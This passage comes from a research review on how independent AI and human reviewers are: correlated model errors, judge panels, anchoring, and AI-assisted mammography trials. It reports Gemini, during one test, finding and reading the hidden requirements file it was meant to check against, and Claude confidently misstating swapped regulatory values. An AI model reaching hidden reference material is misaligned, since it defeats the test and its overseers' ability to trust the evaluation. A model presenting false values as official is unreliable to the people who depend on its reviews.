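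The best of these rates are far above the 25% to 33% for medical reviewers, but the tasks were different. A sign error in an equation is in one place and definitely wrong, whereas a reviewer has to know something about trials to see why a method of assigning patients is biased. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test any human reviewers. They also relied mostly on other language models to judge whether a review had found an error. One of the researchers checked the 132 judgements for a single paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had been too lenient.

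Telling the systems what to look for also helped. A 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error raised Claude's detection rate on astrophysics papers from 36.7% to 52.5%. But the share of clearly false objections among those it raised to clean papers rose from 1% to 19%. Much longer instructions kept the detection rate about the same, at 53.3%, and reduced the share of clearly false objections to 5%.

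Zubeldia's team also measured how much different systems overlapped in the errors they found in the astrophysics papers. They compared six reviewers, two of which pooled the findings of all three models, and the correlations between pairs ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54. The table uses Skepthical and a version of Claude that could run code and had detailed instructions. The last column combines their published detection rates and correlations using the formula for two reviewers with unequal miss rates.

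| Errors | Skepthical | Claude with tools | Both, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 98% |
| Citations | 47% | 27% | 60% |
| All four kinds | 71% | 61% | 83% |

The correlation is only about 0.04 for both numbers and citations, so the two systems' misses are close to independent. Together they would catch nearly every numerical error but miss 40% of the citation errors, because each misses so many of those. Making the systems more independent would hardly help. Skepthical found more citation errors than the other systems largely because it had to open the cited papers, which Claude could have done but didn't.

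### Overlap between AI and human reviewers

Kim and colleagues studied criticisms of real papers rather than planting errors. They collected the official reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 of the criticisms.

The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 79.1% for the worst. The AI systems fell in between, at 82% to 86%. A common mistake was to complain that a paper had left something out when it hadn't. For example, Claude objected that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in its data, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. But the AI systems' correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2 met the standards for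 correctness, importance and evidence in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer.

Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's report, and fewer than half concerned the same part of the paper. We would expect this if each reviewer independently found about a quarter of the problems, roughly the rate in the planted-error experiments. But low overlap can't confirm that, because nobody knows how many problems these papers had, and the reviewers may all have missed the same ones. Some of the criticisms were also wrong or matters of taste, and two people are less likely to share those.

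An AI reviewer made about 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, almost the same share as a second human would. Three AI reviewers together made 46.3%, which is about what two independent reviewers would make. Three independent reviewers would have made about 61%. Of the human criticisms that met all three quality standards, one AI reviewer made 36.3% and three made 59.2%, again close to the result for two independent reviewers.

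The AI systems also repeated one another. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. About 21% of these pairs made the same point when both reviews came from AI systems, compared with about 3% when both came from humans. This sixfold difference probably exaggerates the contrast, because the AI reviews averaged only 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8. Two human reviews therefore produce over four times as many pairs, most of which are bound to be about different things. A rough calculation from those averages gives 3.7 matches between two AI reviews and 2.6 between two human reviews. Relative to the length of the reviews, AI systems overlap about three times as much as people do.

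Kim and colleagues allowed the AI systems at most five criticisms per paper, which also limited what they could catch. In a later test, the newer GPT-5.4 matched 26.6% of the best human criticisms when limited to five of its own and 42.3% when limited to 15. An editor who uses AI reviewers to search for errors should probably remove such limits before paying for more reviewers.

About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, but rated them highly important less often than the criticisms that humans had also made. Some came from checks that human reviewers rarely have time to do. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared the equations in a physics paper with the authors' code and found that they didn't clearly agree. The scientist who assessed that criticism was impressed, and admitted to not regularly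 checking code because it takes so long.

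## Whether AI reviewers share the errors of AI authors

If a language model wrote the technical manual and the editor also replaces Anna and Ben with language models, the editor has to consider whether the two reviewers miss the same mistakes and also whether each tends to miss the kinds of mistakes the author makes. A reviewer that does will have a higher miss rate on this manual than on one by a different author.

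### Four ways for one model to review another

A language model works from its context, the text of the current conversation, and ordinarily retains nothing from one conversation to the next. The editor can therefore control the information a reviewing model receives far more easily than a hospital can control what one nurse tells another.

The simplest arrangement is to ask the AI author to check its work in the same conversation. The editor could also ask the same model in a new session, ask a different model, or combine the verdicts of several models.

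| Arrangement | Conditions for independence it meets | What author and reviewer still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | None | The author's reasoning, training and sources |
| Fresh session, same model | The reviewer can't see how the author reached its answer | Training and sources |
| Different model | As above, and the training differs at least in part | Some training text, and any sources the editor gives both |
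| Panel of different models | As above for each member, if none sees another's verdict | As above, and the members share training text with one another |

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) calls the first condition context independence and the second model independence. Song adds that a reviewer should have no memory of earlier review rounds and should not be subordinate to the author, and warns that a different model may have been trained on the same data. A false claim that is common on the internet could mislead every member of a panel, much as a misprinted data sheet would mislead both Anna and Ben. None of the four arrangements provides a separate source of information, but a test or a formal specification (both covered in the next section) sometimes can.

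### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. (This is not the Kim who led the study of *Nature* papers.) They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. The models matched about 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

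Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size or design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. An editor who uses the two most accurate models available may therefore get two whose remaining mistakes are unusually similar.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem. Question writers often include one tempting wrong answer, and people choose it too. Where the answer key is wrong, good models would also agree on the correct answer and be counted as sharing an error. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a value of r.

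A reviewer can pass an author's mistake by making the same mistake itself. Suppose an author model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, a judge model gets 30 wrong, and 25 of these are questions both get wrong. The judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the 25, the judge accepts 15 wrong answers. It also rejects the author's right answers to the five questions that only the judge gets wrong. It therefore marks 70 answers as right, when the true number is 60. If the two matched on only a third of the 25, it would mark about 63 as right.

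When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

AI authors can also share errors when they write freely. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that three models wrote from identical prompts and reported only three vulnerabilities that were unique to one model. The shared prompts may be partly responsible, since no model had a reason to guard against a danger that the prompt didn't mention.

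### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

The effective number of reviewers is the number of fully independent reviewers that would carry as much information as a panel with correlated errors. To calculate it, suppose that n reviewers have the same error rate, that the variance of one reviewer's errors is v, and that the average correlation between two reviewers' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

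v × (1 + (n−1)r) / n.

For m independent reviewers, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

A panel of n reviewers whose errors have correlation r is equivalent to m independent reviewers, where m equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.4 even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones.

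*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges.

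All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best model. An editor would first need to test the candidate models on work with known errors.

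Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Separate reviewers also fail together when some items are harder than others, as the variance result from software engineering predicts. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. But items that are hard for people aren't always hard for models, so difficulty may explain more than 7%.

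Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that picked the better of two answers. Their main panel had five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each prompted in two ways to make ten judges. The average correlation was 0.206, so the formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, matching the figure they report.

They then compared several panels on the same 400 items. "Frontier" here means the leading companies' most capable models.

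| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | r | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel of three frontier models from different companies has the lowest effective number of independent judges in the table, but its majority vote is the most accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Ten poor judges can provide more independent information than three good ones and still give worse answers.

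Mistakes in the answer key can also greatly inflate the measured correlation between accurate judges' errors. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, three judges who each truly and independently erred on 4% of items would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.46. The main panel was much less affected because its judges made many errors of their own. When the researchers flipped up to 10% of its reference answers at random, the correlation rose only from about 0.21 to 0.23.

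Among the six frontier models, those from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as models from one company. The average between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Despite this lower correlation, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that a frontier judge and a weaker open-weight one would both be wrong on about 5% of items, the same as two frontier judges from different companies. The mixed pair would disagree on 35% of items, compared with 11% for the frontier pair, so the editor would have to settle three times as many disputes for about the same result.

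The effective number is even less useful for predicting how many errors a whole panel will miss. Because r was 0.375 for both the earlier manual with 50 hard errors and the one with 20 errors that nobody finds, ten reviewers would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones in either case. But they would miss one error in the first manual and 20 in the second.

### A judge that works differently

If language models make similar errors because they work in similar ways, a judge with a different design might catch what they miss. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language model can reason in words before it answers. The researchers had both kinds make the same 5,003 judgments, such as whether a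 chemistry answer met a stated requirement, and compared the results with human labels.

Three language models repeated 96.0% of the errors about which the decision model Jev was most confident. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated 50.3%. For the Decider, another decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

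A second judge added little accuracy when Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model referred its least certain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible cut-off for referral, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Its main advantage was lower cost, because the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

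The two kinds of judge may be less different than they look. The Decider is adapted from the language model Qwen, so it differs more in how it answers than in where its knowledge came from. Many of the judgments were ratings on a scale, and Jev and the language models mostly gave lower ratings than people did. The researchers accept that this could be because the human raters followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared "errors" occurred because Jev and the language models didn't know those conventions.

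### Searching for errors nobody has pointed out

All these judges received an answer to evaluate. A reviewer of the manual has to search for errors without knowing where they are or whether there are any. Two models that would both reject a wrong voltage if someone asked about it might both miss it on page 212. The editor therefore can't use the correlations from judging panels to predict how much two searches will overlap.

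AI reviewers still miss many errors when they search for them. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system identified the error in 27% of the papers. It recorded some of the other errors in its working notes but left them out of its final review. The systems in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found about 46% of surface errors in mathematics.

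Newer models miss many errors even when they only have to accept or reject a short piece of work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches (changes to a program) written by AI agents. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The reviewers could run the code, and they accepted 45% to 51% of the wrong patches at their highest effort setting and 65% to 78% at their lowest.

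Those rates may be too pessimistic, because for 32 of the 55 patches the stricter test may have required something the original request didn't. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose own software uses an AI reviewer in this way. The researchers varied the reviewer's effort but not its relation to the author, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model is worse at reviewing work by models from its own family.

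Song's experiment varies the relation between author and reviewer. It used 30 short pieces in Korean (programs, tutorials and scripts for talks), which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, according to Song's logs. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten arrangements, including Claude in the same conversation, Claude in a fresh session, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

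In Song's comparison, reviewing in a fresh session was not significantly better than reviewing in the same conversation. A fresh session hides the author's reasoning from the reviewer and is the easiest condition for an editor to arrange. Song scored reviews with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of errors a review finds with the share of its objections that are correct. Fresh sessions scored 28.6 and same-conversation reviews scored 27.1 (p = 0.26). Same-conversation reviews found slightly more of the errors, 28.3% compared with 27.1%.

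Using a different model for the second review helped more than using the same model again. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews matched 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant, but GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. The GPT-5.4 set in the mixed pair matched 64 errors on its own, while the three full sets of Claude reviews matched 56, 37 and 29. On the 145 errors where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair matched 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That difference wasn't significant, and the data are compatible with the mixed pair being anywhere from 2 percentage points worse to 10 better.

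The mixed pair still missed more of the same errors than independent reviewers would have. Claude matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 on both lists, so together they found 85 and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54. The correlation between the two reviewers' misses was about 0.31. Adding a Gemini review raised the total found only from 85 to 87.

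Polya's method would have misled an editor here. Even after every false alarm is removed, it estimates 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in all, which implies that 17 remain undetected. The actual number is 65. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) treats such an estimate as only a minimum when misses are correlated, and shows how checking a sample of the unmarked items would give a better one.

Song's results need more caution than most in this report. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. During an audit, Song found that in one set of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the records. Song excluded that set, but the other same-model records also lack the raw output needed to check them. A program decided whether a review had found each error, and it could count an error as found just because the review named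 the right line. The program also compared keywords with a Korean answer key, so it may have undercounted the errors found by the many Claude reviews written in English.

A more basic problem is that the author model apparently planted the errors on purpose, in separate sessions, rather than making them by mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that a valve opens clockwise, it will write that error and probably miss it on review. Planted errors don't have this shared cause, so the experiment may understate the advantage of an outside reviewer.

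### Reviewing mistakes that models really made

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested review on genuine mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and then each model reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return a final program. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

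| Author | Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own wrong drafts, so a model can correct many of its own mistakes. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts, but it was also the better programmer. GPT-5.5 should have had an outsider's advantage on Claude's ten wrong drafts, but each model fixed three. Ten drafts are too few to rule out such an advantage, but the table supports choosing a capable reviewer more than choosing an unrelated one.

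The reviewer may have made some of these repairs without finding an error. A reviewer that ignores the draft and solves the problem again will sometimes succeed by luck, and none of the arrangements included a measure of how often the author would have succeeded on a second attempt. Letting a reviewer rewrite the work can also do harm. In the last row, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's correct programs, which left the set worse than before. If the editor had asked for objections and checked each one, those would have been 13 false alarms.

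### Showing a model the earlier findings

If a model reviews the manual after another model has done so, the editor has to decide whether to show it the first model's list of errors. Most of the evidence concerns scores and labels, and it shows that models copy them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to mark answers out of five. Seven gave lower marks when the prompt included an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of four. The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but only 0.05 for code review.

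In a separate test on a company's data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into errors. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor telling it to disregard the earlier score reduced the drop in scores.

This resembles the way English mammogram readers copied recalls. But the earlier scores in this study were arbitrary, so Kapetanovic and colleagues measured only the harm a bad first opinion can do, without testing whether a good one might help.

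Hiding the first result from a reviewer also may not make the review independent if that result has already influenced the evidence the reviewer receives. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. One model gathers evidence and another judges it, and both can see a risk score from an earlier stage. Hiding the score from the judge didn't make its verdict independent, because the first model had still seen the score when gathering the evidence. Similarly, if Anna chooses which pages of the data sheet Ben receives, her opinion can influence him even if he never sees her marks.

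Even telling a model the number of errors can act as a hint. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested models with and without the correct number of errors in the prompt. When the prompt included the number, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the real errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did improve at identifying errors, from 0.28 to 0.51, so the effect depends on the model.

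Few experiments compare separate and sequential searches directly. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), one of Song's earlier reports, three separate reviews combined by majority vote had an F1 of 39.3, compared with 30.3 for a version with successive rounds. Majority voting removes false alarms that only one review raised, so the voting may account for some of the gap. Song declines to rely on the earlier report's conclusions in the later paper.

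Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, came closest to addressing the editor's question. Kwon had AI reviewers look for planted defects in eight pieces of code, running each case three times. After a first pass, the reviewers did a second pass either with or without access to the list that a different family of models had produced. They found the defect in 18 of 24 runs with the list and 22 of 24 without it.

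The apparent advantage of hiding the list arose before the second pass began. The first pass had already found 20 defects in the group where the list would be hidden and 15 in the other, although both received identical prompts. The second pass then added two defects where the list was hidden and three where it was visible. After correcting for the repeated runs on each case, Kwon found no significant difference (p = 0.5), and estimates that a useful test would need 12 to 25 cases rather than more runs of the same eight.

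## How people can review AI-generated work without being led by it

A person who reads a finished AI answer is a non-blinded second reader. If a language model wrote the manual, giving Ben a clean copy no longer keeps his judgment independent, because the text itself is the first opinion. To form his own judgment first, he would have to work out the answers from the data sheets before opening the manual. That takes much longer than reading the manual, so the editor needs to know what it would achieve.

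### What changes when the person judges first

The best experiments on this come from medicine, where a doctor can study an image or a case before seeing the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers with each X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

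Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a similar randomised trial in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), with 70 doctors, six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven doctors could use the AI from the start, and 43 wrote down their diagnoses and next steps before consulting it.

| | Fogliato and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the AI's answer came first | 91% | 85% |
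| Score when the person judged first | 90% | 82% |
| Score of the AI alone | 94% | 87% |
| Average time, AI first and person first | About 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups | 631 and 688 seconds per case |

Neither difference in score was statistically significant. The doctors' results are compatible with judging first lowering scores by up to about 8 points or raising them by up to about 2. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by about 9 points.

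The radiologists' accuracy is less informative than it looks because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present. Someone who called every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group. The share of real findings missed is a better measure, and it was almost the same for radiologists who saw the AI's answers first (16%) and those who made their own judgments first (17%).

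Judging first added no measurable time for the radiologists, but it added about a minute per case for the doctors, or a minute and a half after Everett and colleagues excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

A flaw in the doctors' trial may have hidden some of the benefit of judging first. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it seems to have copied them anyway. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them and 3% when it didn't. These doctors therefore got a less independent second opinion than planned. An editor can avoid this by having the AI answer in a separate session that never contains the person's answer.

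### How often people adopt the AI's errors

Judging first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI. When it reported a finding, 71% of those who saw its answer right away agreed, compared with 65% of those who had judged first. For findings that radiologists seldom dispute, Fogliato and colleagues also separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

| | AI's answer first | Person judged first |
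|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right, so it would improve average accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold is very rough, because the differences are small compared with their margins of error. But the tradeoff explains why, in an experiment with a good AI, people who see its answer first can copy more of its errors without being less accurate overall. An editor who cares most about the AI's mistakes, because nobody else will catch them, might still prefer to judge first.

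Wrong advice can do much more damage when people have learned to trust its source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Part of each gap is presumably because the correct suggestions helped. The experimenters also chose how many suggestions would be wrong, so we can learn little from the results about how often a real system would mislead anyone.

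Agreement with an AI's error doesn't prove that the person copied it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers agreed with 70% of the AI's misses. But they might have overlooked many of the same findings without the AI, and it greatly improved their overall performance.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI help. On 122 items, seeing the AI's top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. The researchers read this difference as a sign of overreliance. Any overreliance was mild, because people did no worse with the AI's wrong answers than alone. The same imbalance didn't appear when people answered parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers.

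Earlier findings are also mixed on whether people do better when they make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the effect of this order "not entirely clear", although a large 2019 study by Green and Chen found that people did better when they judged first.

### Who should compare the two answers

The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its results, and stood by their own view in about 95% of disagreements. The AI was more accurate than they were, so some of those disagreements must have been chances to correct a mistake. They rated it useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group.

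Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) behaved quite differently. They estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their final estimates gave the AI's number about as much weight as their own, whether or not that made them more accurate. The AI seemed to influence them more under time pressure. Perhaps people find it easier to move a percentage halfway than to reverse a "yes", which would explain some of the difference from the radiologists.

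In both studies, the person who had just given an answer also decided what to do when the AI disagreed. The radiologists mostly ignored the disagreement, and the pathologists mostly chose an answer between their own and the AI's, but neither approach shows who was right. Judging before seeing the AI's answer still produces two separate answers, which the editor can keep so that a third person can investigate the disagreements. Breast screening programmes already do this with human readers, and researchers have now tried it with an AI as one of the readers.

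### Two ways to add AI to breast screening

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI worked as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The trial found this triple reading superior to conventional double reading. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) say in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* that the trial's use of AI detected slightly more cancers but sent 38% more cases to arbitration.

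Keeping the readers separate leads to extra discussions, as it did when human second readers worked blinded. The people in these discussions can also dismiss what the AI found if they repeat the radiologists' original mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, notes that arbitration can likewise correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

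In the MASAI trial in Sweden, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they were not blinded to its findings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table uses group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, interval cancer rates from HealthDay (2026), and sensitivity and specificity from epocrates. The two rows of counts are calculated from those figures.

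| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers, the trial's closest measure of missed errors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial wasn't large enough to show superiority. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

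The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from the 76 or so extra cancers found at screening. If all of these would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It didn't, so most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have surfaced later or never. Finding them early may well save lives, but it isn't the same as catching 76 cancers that two radiologists would have missed.

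MASAI is still good evidence against the simplest worry about non-blinded review. Radiologists who saw the AI's marks, usually with no second radiologist behind them, did at least as well as two radiologists without AI, and they had fewer images to read. The trial can't show whether they would have done better by looking at the images before seeing the marks, because everyone in the AI group worked the same way. ScreenTrustCAD can't show this either, because none of its radiologists saw the AI's result before reading. Comparing the two trials wouldn't settle the question, because they also differ in who read each image and what happened after a disagreement. A direct test would keep the AI, the number of readers and the arbitration rule the same, and vary only when the marks appeared.

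In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after an AI or another radiologist had marked them. Where the first reader had missed a cancer, the second found it in 20 of 52 readings, or 38%. Second readers also dismissed 13 of the first readers' 316 correct findings, and all 13 were the AI's. No second readers worked from unmarked images, so the study can't show how often they would have found the missed cancers without seeing the marks.

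The study did vary whether the second reader knew who had made the marks. Telling them raised the rate at which they corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were also about twice as likely to overturn an AI's error as a colleague's, mostly by removing the AI's false alarms. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI, though these results don't obviously favor it.

### Checks that don't rely on reading the work

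Whether reviewers work in parallel or in sequence, they can miss an error because nothing in the text looks wrong. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular for this reason, since the reviewer checks the code against itself rather than against what it was supposed to do. Using a model from another company makes the reviewers less alike but doesn't give either of them the customer's requirements.

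Zietsman proposes writing the requirements beforehand in a form that a computer can test. For a program that splits a list into pages, one requirement might be that, with ten items at five per page, items six to ten appear on the second page. The computer runs the program on that example and reports a failure if the result differs, even if the code looks sensible to every reviewer.

Three small experiments illustrate the argument. Zietsman planted one bug in each of five functions and had AI reviewers check each function five times without seeing the requirements. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, so written requirements would not have helped it find more. When the bugs broke professional conventions, it found three of them every time, another in four of the five runs, and the last in none.

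The third experiment used four AI reviewers and another five bugs. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five runs and confidently stated that the swapped values were the official ones, while Gemini caught the error every time. None of the four reviewers ever noticed a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes.

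The tests based on written requirements caught every bug in all three experiments, but this was almost guaranteed because each test targeted a bug that its author already knew about. Real requirements would leave things out. The experiments still show that a reference can supply a fact that every reviewer lacks.

They also show how easily the answer can leak. In one run, comments in the code stated the convention that the reviewer was supposed to know. In another, Gemini found the requirements on the computer and read them before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat the test with Gemini's file access blocked. An editor who hides a reference answer from an AI reviewer needs to check that the reviewer can't open the file.

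Tests written by the AI author have the same weakness as its own review. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models concentrated on the kinds of mistakes such models make, whereas people's mistakes were more varied. If the model misunderstands a requirement, its program will probably still pass its own test. A person should therefore write the test from the requirement, without having seen the program. If the requirement itself is wrong, both the program and the test will contain the error.

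For a written report, the nearest equivalent to independent review is to look up each figure in its source and redo the calculation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with language models reviewing AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers were told the error rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When they believed the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

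Across the experiment, all 20 reviews that opened a source line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 missed errors were in reviews that never opened such a line. Reading the brief more carefully would probably not have helped, since a wrong figure can look plausible. People may not behave like these models, but asking Anna to note the source line for each figure she approves would at least show the editor which ones she had looked up.

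### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics offers the strictest outside check on AI-generated work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results also have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

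Errors emerged within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, says that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the sign error was in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

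Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody outside the company knows how thoroughly the audit covered the rest, and outside mathematicians had barely started reading.

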